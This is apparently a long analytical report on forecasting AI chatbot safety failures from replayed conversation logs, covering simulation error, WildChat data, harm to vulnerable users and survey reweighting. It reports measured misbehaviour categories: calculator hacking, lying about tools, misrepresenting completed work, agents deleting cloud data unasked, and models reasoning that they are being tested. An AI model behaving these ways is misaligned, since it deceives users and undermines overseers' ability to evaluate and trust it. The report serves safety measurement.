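The correlation between forecast and observed rates is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome. The categories range from about 2 to more than 300 failures per 100,000, and common failures tend to stay common. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. For GPT-5.4 alone, their published figures give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

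The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true change is small. The result for the 11 categories somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories selected for having changed that much. Developers also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

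A developer knows in advance which forecasts differ from the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five were right about the direction of change. The other three (fabricated facts, calculator hacking and harassment) predicted a fall, but the rate rose. OpenAI acknowledges that if the method sometimes makes large errors, a developer who sees a large predicted increase has to wonder whether the simulation produced it.

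Comparing one simulation with another helps predict the direction of change, because errors common to both largely cancel. Replaying conversations gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 and 36.5 with GPT-5.4. Both figures were too low, but a developer comparing them would have expected little change, which is about what happened. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change this way.

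The forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories of unsafe or disallowed replies, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a release decision. The simulation failed to beat GPT-5.2's rates overall, but it would have come close to a tie without its error on calculator hacking. In the registered score, its large loss on fabricated facts and large win on lying about tools almost cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining deficit.

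The researchers also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and they found none when they audited real conversations. A behaviour at that threshold should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit retrospectively found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

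### Separating replay errors from changes in prompts

A forecast can be wrong because people sent the new model different prompts, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the real model worked. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from both its own real conversations and GPT-5.2's.

Suppose the forecast from the old prefixes is 10 failures per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own prefixes gives 20, and the real rate is 60. The first two figures share a model and a simulated environment, so the factor of 2 between them comes from the prefixes. The last two share a model and the same kind of prefix, so the factor of 3 between them comes from the replay environment. Together, the two errors make the forecast too low by a factor of 6. If the real rate had been 10, they would have cancelled and the forecast would have matched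 it.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error in any GPT-5.4 category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

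Emotional reliance is harder to explain. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3, and a change in prefixes could account for a factor of at most 2.5. That would be most of the error, leaving a factor of only 1.2 for the replay environment. But a change in prefixes wouldn't necessarily mean that users had changed. A prefix from GPT-5.4's own log contains GPT-5.4's earlier replies, and if those replies encouraged dependence, the user may have responded in a way that invited more of it. A replay that starts from GPT-5.2's conversations leaves out that build-up. This is only a possible mechanism, but it shows why "prefix shift" covers more than a change in who uses the product.

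The researchers drew prefixes from most of GPT-5.2's time in service, hoping to cover seasonal variation. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better, because failure rates had varied so much from week to week under a single model.

### Later forecasts and coding agents

OpenAI could not properly check its next set of forecasts, which were for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much since publishing them in April that it considered a fair comparison with the model's real failure rates infeasible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassment failures per 100,000 replies. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the sixfold drop therefore probably reflects changes in measurement rather than in the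 models.

The replay itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, and chance could explain most of it. For misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. This tests only the replay environment, because the original conversations and the replays have the same prompts.

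Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they change files and use live services, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased model do that in a test. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

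OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work by agents predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the model's real use inside the company found increases of similar size. But some of the simulated tasks came from employees already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was a weak test of whether old prompts can stand in for new ones.

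Newer agents may also notice that they are in a simulation, even when it replays real tasks. In its September simulation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the model reasoned about being in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% of runs in the original traffic. The original runs came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Leaving out the tasks in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed such awareness barely changed the comparison between them.

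### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat prefixes with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private ChatGPT conversations. A few large errors can raise these averages above the median of 1.5.

An average error only 40% larger is surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years old and come from a very unusual group of users. It suggests that many ordinary failures depend more on the model than on who is asking. WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. It correctly predicted which of two would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

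Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid that reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and used a slightly different list of 19 categories, so its figures are not directly comparable with the original paper's. In it, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That factor is close to the worst case, whereas the original paper's 2.44 is an average.

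WildChat conversations can reveal failures that are specific to a new model. When given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use, even though the models that originally answered those prompts were much older. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category by their failure rates on WildChat and by their failure rates in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order in every category.

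The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents: fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, calculator hacking, lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work, and promising to work in the background. They report "raw" errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That number can't be on the same scale as their average error factor of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour. An error factor is never below 1, and these six categories make up most of the misaligned behaviours they tracked, so errors 37 times as large would have pushed the average above 3.6. Raw ratios can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero, which may explain the difference. The gap was also statistically significant on a second measure designed for rare events, so the weakness is real even if 37 is a poor measure of its size.

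The likely reason is that WildChat conversations are short, so a model has few chances to misreport a long task. Of those sampled, 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. The researchers had no real failure rates to compare with, so this doesn't show that WildChat can forecast how other companies' models will fail. They point out that the rankings may agree because both methods partly measure general quality.

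### What a match on the same log leaves out

Researchers could find WildChat's gaps by comparing it with a better source, OpenAI's own traffic, but they had no outside source to check that traffic against. The GPT-5.4 forecast and the rate measured after release both came from OpenAI traffic with the same exclusions, including opted-out users and Temporary Chats, so comparing the two cannot reveal errors caused by those exclusions.

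The undercoverage formula makes this precise. If *F* is the forecast, *c* the real failure rate inside the filtered log, *n* the rate outside it and *u* the share of replies outside it, then

total error = (*F* − *c*) + *u*(*c* − *n*)

The check after release measures only the first term. The second contains *n*, which does not enter the forecast or the check.

For self-harm, the forecast was 5.5 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 3.7, so the forecast looks slightly too pessimistic. Suppose that 10% of replies fall outside the log and that the model gives unsafe replies about self-harm ten times as often there, at 37 per 100,000. The rate across all replies would then be 0.9 × 3.7 + 0.1 × 37, or about 7.0, and the forecast would be too low. The 10% and the tenfold difference are invented, but the published comparison would be the same if they were true.

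If GPT-5.4 had developed a new habit of misreading uploaded contracts, neither the simulation nor the audit after release would have found it, because both left out conversations with attachments.

Testing OpenAI's forecasts against its own filtered log is like checking a telephone poll by running a second poll from the same directory. If the two polls agree, the method is repeatable and opinion among listed voters has not changed much. The errors in the large vaccination surveys were discovered only because the government had counted doses given to people who never answered a survey. Accurate forecasts on the filtered log, however many there are, will not provide similar evidence about the conversations left out of it.

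An exclusion would affect the comparison if it changed between the forecast and the check. If OpenAI redesigned its privacy menu in February and many more people opted out, their conversations would be in the GPT-5.2 sample but not the GPT-5.4 one. Failure rates would change, and the researchers could easily mistake the cause for a change in what people ask.

The study tests how much prompts changed over a few months among users whose data OpenAI can use. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 ones began on 12 March, so the prompts were roughly six to fifteen weeks apart. In that time some people joined, others left, and those who stayed had time to adapt to a different model. The combined effect of these changes is included in the error from prefix shift, which was at most a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring for an ordinary release, although a factor of 2.5 is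 still the difference between 10 failures per 100,000 and 25.

That limit comes from a single model change between two similar versions of one product. The measurements for GPT-5.4 began a week after launch, so they miss the first days, when people may be experimenting most. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

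## Why harm to vulnerable users is hard to see in an average

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average failure rate can hide serious harm to a small group. A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk of harm from the same reply because of age, health, money, isolation or a similar circumstance. Suppose vulnerable users send 0.5% of messages. One model has 200 failures per 100,000 replies to vulnerable users and 10 per 100,000 to everyone else, for an average of about 11. Its successor has 500 and 8, for an average of about 10.5. The successor looks slightly safer on average, although it fails vulnerable users two and a half times as often.

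A test set built from customer conversations can miss harm to vulnerable users in three ways. Their conversations may be absent from the log, which is undercoverage. They may be in the log but so rare that a sample contains hardly any of the failures that affect these users. Or the sample may contain many of those failures, but nothing in the prompts shows that the users are vulnerable. A larger sample helps only with the second problem.

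### Vulnerable people who are missing from the log

Minors are the clearest case, because a log filtered by stated age, like Chatterji and colleagues', excludes those who give their real age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media published in October 2026, reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot and that they named ChatGPT most often. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has also applied special settings to accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers, so a failure rate measured on adults describes a different version of the product from the one those teenagers use.

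OpenAI can count the teenagers it recognises. Its first report on them put their average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% using it for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. These figures don't measure how well ChatGPT answered them.

The case is less certain for people who choose unrecorded modes for sensitive subjects. Williams and colleagues' sample leaves out Temporary Chats, but it is only an inference that people in distress move their conversations there, and another that the model fails more often there. People in acute distress may instead not stop to choose a privacy mode, so the ordinary log could contain more than its share of crises.

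### Too few conversations to notice

Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 replies. Their detection threshold was 2.86 per 100,000 replies, or about 20 cases in the sample.

A group that sends 0.5% of messages receives about 3,500 of the 700,000 replies. If all 20 cases fall on that group, the model must fail in about 1 in 175 of those replies to reach the threshold. Whenever all failures fall on one group, the failure rate needed within that group is the threshold divided by the group's share of messages.

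The audit might still find a rarer failure. The researchers assume they would notice one that appeared at least ten times. If the model failed in 1 in 350 of the group's replies, the chance of at least ten cases would be about 50%. If it failed in 1 in 700, the chance would be about 3%.

People in a crisis send far fewer than 0.5% of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from October 2025 of how often ChatGPT users show signs of one:

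- 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.
- 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods and users change. If the 0.15% share still holds, it amounts to 1.5 million people a week out of the one billion weekly users claimed for ChatGPT in September 2026.

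More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent danger to the user's safety. This rate is much higher than OpenAI's figures, but it covers more kinds of trouble and counts conversations rather than messages or users, so the difference doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off.

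The table applies GPT-5.4's detection threshold to each of these groups.

| Group | Share of traffic | Expected number in a sample of 700,000 | Failure rate needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 70 | 2 in 7 |
| Signs of emotional attachment | 0.03% | 210 | 1 in 10 |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 350 | 1 in 17 |
| Severe vulnerability, as on Claude.ai | 0.33% | 2,300 | 1 in 117 |
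| Hypothetical group above | 0.5% | 3,500 | 1 in 175 |

So a new model could unexpectedly encourage delusions in a quarter of its replies to messages with signs of psychosis and still fall below the threshold. However, the groups in the table include only messages or conversations that show signs of trouble, and people in trouble also send ordinary messages. If the model fails them on those too, the audit has more chances to detect the problem.

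The threshold applies only to kinds of failure nobody listed in advance. For a listed category such as self-harm, a grader checks every sampled reply, but a high failure rate in a small group can still produce a tiny average. GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000. If all of those replies were to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, and such messages still made up 0.05% of traffic, the model failed on about 7% of them.

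That 7% is only a rough guide, because the same calculation for emotional reliance gives a failure rate above 100%. GPT-5.4 failed in that category 32.1 times per 100,000 replies, while OpenAI had found signs of emotional attachment in 30 messages per 100,000. Either the two measurements use different definitions or such messages have become more common. To know the failure rate among people in crisis, OpenAI would have to identify their messages and grade the replies in the same sample.

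### People whose prompts do not reveal their vulnerability

A 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks a chatbot how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot recommends a calorie deficit, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist. This advice is ordinary for most adults but could trigger a relapse in her. The chatbot ends by suggesting that anyone with a history of disordered eating see a professional.

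The girl is invented, but her reply is a real one from an experiment in *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which tested how much a safety score depends on knowing who asked. The researchers used Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and personal finance, none of which revealed anything about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

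People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each one's age, income, debts, health, family and other circumstances. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse. OpenAI's model o3 scored every reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular clients. The replies were the same each time, so any change in the score came from the information o3 was given about the client.

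| Topic and model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

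For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). The generic score was closest to the scores for clients of low or medium vulnerability.

People often tell a chatbot something about themselves. In a follow-up experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new replies. To choose the facts, they asked professionals which mattered most for safe advice and asked regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, and using one rather than the other made no significant difference to the results.

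Realistic disclosure of five facts in the prompt raised scores for highly vulnerable clients from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between the judge's scores with and without the full profile narrowed but did not close, falling from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance, and from about 2.2 to between 1.3 and 1.4 in health.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because the judge's instructions changed along with its information. When the judge had a user's profile, it could give highly vulnerable users a score one point lower than the normal rules suggested, and users of low vulnerability a score one point higher. This could explain up to half of the two-point drop. It could also explain all of the gap that remained in finance after disclosure, but not all of the larger gap in health.

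The instructions included no such adjustment for clients of medium vulnerability, so their scores are better evidence. In health, their scores were still 0.5 to 1.0 points below the generic score, while in finance they were at most 0.3 points below. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge who knows the user will find more risk in health advice, but weaker evidence of how much more.

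The study has other limits. Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. The researchers treat the similar pattern across all three models as a sign of reliability, but the same judge scored all of them and could have made the same mistake each time. The profiles were invented, with three for each level of vulnerability in each of eight themes. The researchers looked for questions whose safest answer depends heavily on the person's circumstances, so the gap would probably be smaller for a random sample.

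One of their two detailed examples is also less convincing than the anorexia case. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The researchers object to the reply's advice to put the money in a savings account, where it would earn less than he pays in interest on the debt. But that advice applies only while he decides what to do, and the next step in the reply is to pay off expensive debt.

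The girl recovering from anorexia is at risk whether or not the model is to blame. If the failure rate is meant to measure the model's mistakes, it is reasonable to object that a model can't fail a person it knows nothing about. But the model could have done better without knowing her history, for instance by asking about it first or by putting the warning before the instructions.

A uniform sample of the log could contain the right number of questions from vulnerable users, and the grader would still pass dangerous replies to them for lack of the information that would show the danger. This is not a coverage error, because these users are in both the log and the sample. Grading ten times as many conversations would not supply the missing information.

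### What happens when the model knows who is asking

Kempermann and colleagues' main experiment varied the information given to the judge, whereas Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, varied the information given to the model. They wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. A second version of each question hinted that the user was a child. For the question about lying, it mentioned a school friend's drawing. In a third condition, the original question came with an instruction saying that the model was talking to a child of that age.

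Thirteen models answered the questions, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a child. When a question gave no hint that the user was a child, the models' averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.3. Hints raised scores by 0.9 points on average, and stating the age raised them by a further 0.8. The researchers included questions without hints because many of the real children's questions they found online, as reported by parents and teachers, gave no obvious sign that a child was asking.

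A reply could score low here without being dangerous. The most common fault, in 88% of replies to questions without hints, was an explanation that did not suit the child's stage of development. An adult who asked the same question would probably have been happy with it. But the judge also found that 80% of these replies lacked adequate safeguards, such as a suggestion that the child talk to a trusted adult.

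Models may fail to protect vulnerable users even when they are told who is asking. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes U-SafeBench, a test in which 18 models received a description of the user and a request that would be harmless from most people. A pregnant user might ask to buy beer, or someone with depression might ask how much of a sleeping pill is dangerous. The 157 descriptions covered medical conditions and criminal records. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the 1,507 requests that the researchers considered harmful for that user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%.

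That average includes three models built to classify harmful content rather than to talk to users. Without them it is about 21%, which is still low. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A more basic problem is that U-SafeBench counts only a refusal as safe. A model that explained the risk of the sleeping pill and directed the user to a crisis line would fail if it also answered the question. U-SafeBench also rewards some debatable refusals, such as declining to help someone with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita.

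Newer tests concentrate on children. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 prompts, some written as if by a child who was becoming dependent on the chatbot or was in a mental health crisis. The models failed on 2% to 58% of the prompts. Language models generated the prompts, and a clinical psychologist rated 73% of those reviewed as very realistic. Like other sets of deliberately difficult cases, CAREBench can compare models but can't show how often such failures happen in real conversations.

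Eight of CAREBench's twelve categories concern people who use a chatbot to harm a child, for example by writing messages to gain the child's trust. A log would contain the request and the reply, but the vulnerable person in these cases is the child, not the user, so even a record of every user's age and health would not show who was in danger.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health cases where the testers thought it should. The institute also registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

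According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. It said that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours to take effect, which means many tests may have ended before parental alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. This dispute is about the alerts, and the linking delay would not obviously explain the missed crisis referrals.

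The finding about adult accounts suggests that automatic age estimates may miss teenagers who remain in a log because they gave a false age. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI's system also estimates age from the times of day an account is active and how it is used, and adult testers may not have imitated a teenager's habits well enough to trigger it.

### Reporting the worst-off group beside the average

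A developer could publish the highest failure rate of any group next to the overall average. In the example at the start of this section, readers would see that the highest rate had risen from 200 to 500 per 100,000 while the average fell slightly. Kempermann and colleagues recommend breaking down safety results by level of vulnerability for this reason.

An average also treats every failure as equally bad, but failures by definition do more harm to vulnerable users. If a failure does ten times as much harm to them as to anyone else, the harm in the example rises from about 20 units per 100,000 replies to about 33. A developer could publish this weighted average, but somebody would have to justify the factor of ten. A worst-group rate doesn't require such a factor, although it ignores the group's size.

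Sharma and colleagues showed that a developer can divide results this way. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect the user's own values. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, which lowered the average. The risk also rose with the user's vulnerability, though the same model rated both from the same conversation, which could exaggerate the connection.

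These failures would be hard to find through complaints. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

The main objections to reporting group rates concern privacy, sensitive labels and small samples. To calculate a rate for people with depression, a developer has to know or guess who has it. To limit the intrusion, Sharma and colleagues had a model classify conversations one at a time and published only totals and summaries of many conversations. But that method finds only people whose vulnerability is visible in a single conversation, so it would miss the girl who asks an ordinary question about losing weight. Finding her would require combining her conversations or linking them to other records, which is much more intrusive.

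A label can also do harm if the company uses it for anything besides measurement. U-SafeBench rewards a model for refusing to tell someone with a conviction for arson how to start a fire quickly, although that person might be going camping. A user with a wrongly inferred diagnosis could lose access to ordinary help and never learn why. The company could reduce this risk by keeping its evaluation labels out of the live product.

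Labelling mistakes also distort the group's failure rate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 messages come from people in a crisis, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, or about 100 messages. If the model fails on 20% of the true crisis messages and none of the others, its failure rate in the flagged group will be less than 2%, so the published worst-group rate will be less than a tenth of the true one.

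Small samples cause a different error. If a developer grades 350 replies to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 850 per 100,000. And if the developer compares many groups, the worst one will often look bad by chance. With 20 groups of 3,500 replies each, and a true failure rate of 100 per 100,000 in every group, the average group would have 3.5 failures. The worst would typically have seven, so the developer would report a worst-group rate of 200 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

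The choice of groups matters too, since every group rate is an average. A rate for all teenagers would mostly reflect conversations about homework and could hide harm to those with eating disorders. Dividing the groups further would reveal more but leave fewer replies in each. A developer could manage this tradeoff by naming a few groups before looking at the results, publishing a margin of error with each rate, and sampling more conversations from the smallest groups.

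## When reweighting the log helps and when it cannot

A developer who knows which groups are underrepresented in the log can count their conversations more heavily when calculating a failure rate. Pollsters have long weighted answers this way, although the two large vaccination surveys remained inaccurate after weighting. Reweighting takes little extra work because it reuses replies that the developer has already graded. It can correct only for differences that the developer has recorded, such as country or account age.

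### Post-stratification

Suppose a company expects its next launch to attract many new customers and wants to forecast the new model's failure rate in the following months. It replays its log with the new model, grades the replies, and groups them by how long each user has had an account: up to a month (newcomers), between a month and a year (recent users), or more than a year (established users).

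| Group | Share of log | Share of target | Failures per 100,000 replies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established users | 80% | 60% | 10 | 0.75 |
| Recent users | 18% | 30% | 20 | 1.67 |
| Newcomers | 2% | 10% | 100 | 5 |

The raw failure rate in the log is 0.80 × 10 + 0.18 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 13.6 per 100,000. Post-stratification keeps each group's failure rate but replaces its share of the log with its share of the target population:

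weighted rate = Σ (*Nⱼ* × *rⱼ*) / Σ *Nⱼ*

Here *Nⱼ* is the number of replies that group *j* will receive in the target population, *rⱼ* is the group's failure rate in the log, and Σ means a sum over all groups. The example gives 0.60 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.10 × 100 = 22 per 100,000, so the raw rate was 38% too low. Weighting each graded reply by its group's target share divided by its log share gives the same answer.

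Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is approximately the actual sample size divided by 1 plus the variance of the weights. *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples* (Bradley, 2023) uses this common approximation to combine weighting with Meng's identity. The variance here is 0.45, so the effective sample size is 1/1.45, or about 69%, of the actual size.

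That figure overstates the precision in this example because it assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group, whereas newcomers have both the largest weight and the highest failure rate. With the failure rates in the table, the weighted sample is only about 34% as informative as a random sample of the same size from the target population. If the company grades 200,000 replies, about 4,000 will be to newcomers, and about four of those will be failures. Each of the four adds 2.5 per 100,000 to the weighted rate, which is 22 per 100,000 with a 95% margin of error of about 11.

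In a small sample, the extra noise from weighting can add more error than weighting removes by correcting the bias. With fewer than about 72,000 graded replies, the raw rate would typically be closer to the truth than the weighted rate, despite its bias.

### Other ways to calculate a corrected rate

**Raking** reweights the log using a separate total for each trait, so the company can use it when it knows how many future users will be newcomers and how many will write in Hindi, but not how many will be both. The company adjusts the weights until the account ages match the target, then adjusts them until the languages match. The second step slightly disturbs the first, so the company repeats the cycle until both match. However, raking keeps the log's pattern of combinations. If few newcomers in the log write in Hindi but most future ones will, matching the two totals will not fully correct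 the difference.

**Inverse-propensity weighting** weights each logged reply by 1 divided by its propensity, which is its chance of being in the log. Suppose the target is a million replies, and the log holds 80,000 of the 600,000 to established users, 18,000 of the 300,000 to recent users and 2,000 of the 100,000 to newcomers. The propensities are 13.3%, 6% and 2%, so the weights are 7.5, 16.7 and 50. These are ten times the weights in the table and give the same rate of 22.

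Propensities are useful because a statistical model can estimate them from many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as days since sign-up. But the log contains no unlogged conversations, so a developer can't tell from the log alone which characteristics make a conversation more likely to be logged. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) solves this with a second sample drawn at random from the whole population. This sample has to record the same characteristics, but it doesn't need to record the outcome. A developer could therefore use account records from customers outside the log without reading or grading their conversations.

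**Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP)** deals with groups that are too small to have reliable failure rates of their own. If the 4,000 newcomers in the sample wrote equally in 20 languages, each language would have 200 replies. A language with one failure would show a rate of 500 per 100,000, and most would show zero. MRP instead fits a model such as

log-odds of failure = baseline + account-age effect + language effect + topic effect

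The model assumes that the effects of language come from a common bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width from the data. This pulls the estimates for languages with few replies towards those for similar users. A language with one failure in 200 replies gets an estimate well below that rate, and a language with no failures gets an estimate above zero. The company then averages the estimated rates with the post-stratification formula. Each kind of failure needs its own model, so OpenAI's 20 categories would need 20 models.

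**Doubly robust estimation** combines a model that predicts failures with weights that correct its mistakes:

corrected rate = (average predicted rate in the target) + (weighted average in the log of actual minus predicted failures)

Suppose the model predicts the first two groups' rates correctly but predicts 40 per 100,000 for newcomers instead of 100. The average prediction for the target is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. In the log, the prediction for newcomers is 60 too low. With the right weights, newcomers count for 10%, so the correction is 6 and the total is 22. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the average prediction is already 22 and needs no correction. The method fails if both are wrong. For example, with the prediction of 40 and no weighting, newcomers would count for only 2% in the correction, and the result would be 16 + 1.2 = 17.2.

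Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 20,000, in which the outcome depended on four variables. Leaving one variable out of the weighting model made the estimate from weights alone inaccurate, and leaving it out of the prediction model did the same to the estimate from predictions alone. The doubly robust estimate remained accurate in both cases. They did not test leaving the variable out of both models, as would happen if a developer had never recorded it.

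### Overlap

All these methods depend on overlap, which means that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of appearing in the log. They also assume no hidden differences, meaning that logged cases in a group fail as often as unlogged cases in the same group.

Suppose the log contains no newcomers. Their weight would be 10% divided by zero, and there would be no replies to apply it to. A program that dropped the empty group and rescaled the other two would report (6 + 6) / 0.9, or 13.3 per 100,000. Merging newcomers with recent users would give 14. The true rate is still 22, but the log is consistent with any rate from 12, if the model never failed newcomers, to 10,012, if it always did.

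A model can fill the gap by extrapolating, for instance from recent users having more failures than established ones. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) points out that this rests on subjective belief rather than evidence. Chen and colleagues say that their condition cannot hold when certain cases are sure to be left out, but they do not pursue the problem.

If newcomers make up 2% of the log, estimates for them may be imprecise, which more grading can improve, but no amount of grading will help if the log contains no newcomers. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) includes some simulations in which an under-represented group had a chance of inclusion and others in which part of the group was excluded. When the group had a chance of inclusion, overlap still held and a model-based estimate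 performed well.

Whether an exclusion breaks overlap depends on how the developer defines the groups. People who opt out of data sharing have no chance of being in OpenAI's test sets. If "opted-out users" is a group, it is empty and has no weight. If the groups are countries, every country has logged members, so the calculation runs, but it assumes, for example, that the model fails as often for opted-out Brazilians as for other Brazilians. Grouping by country turns the overlap problem into one of hidden differences within groups, which is harder to notice.

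### Hidden differences

Now suppose the log does contain newcomers, with 100 failures per 100,000 replies, but future newcomers will have 300. The true rate will be 6 + 6 + 30 = 42 per 100,000, nearly double the weighted estimate of 22.

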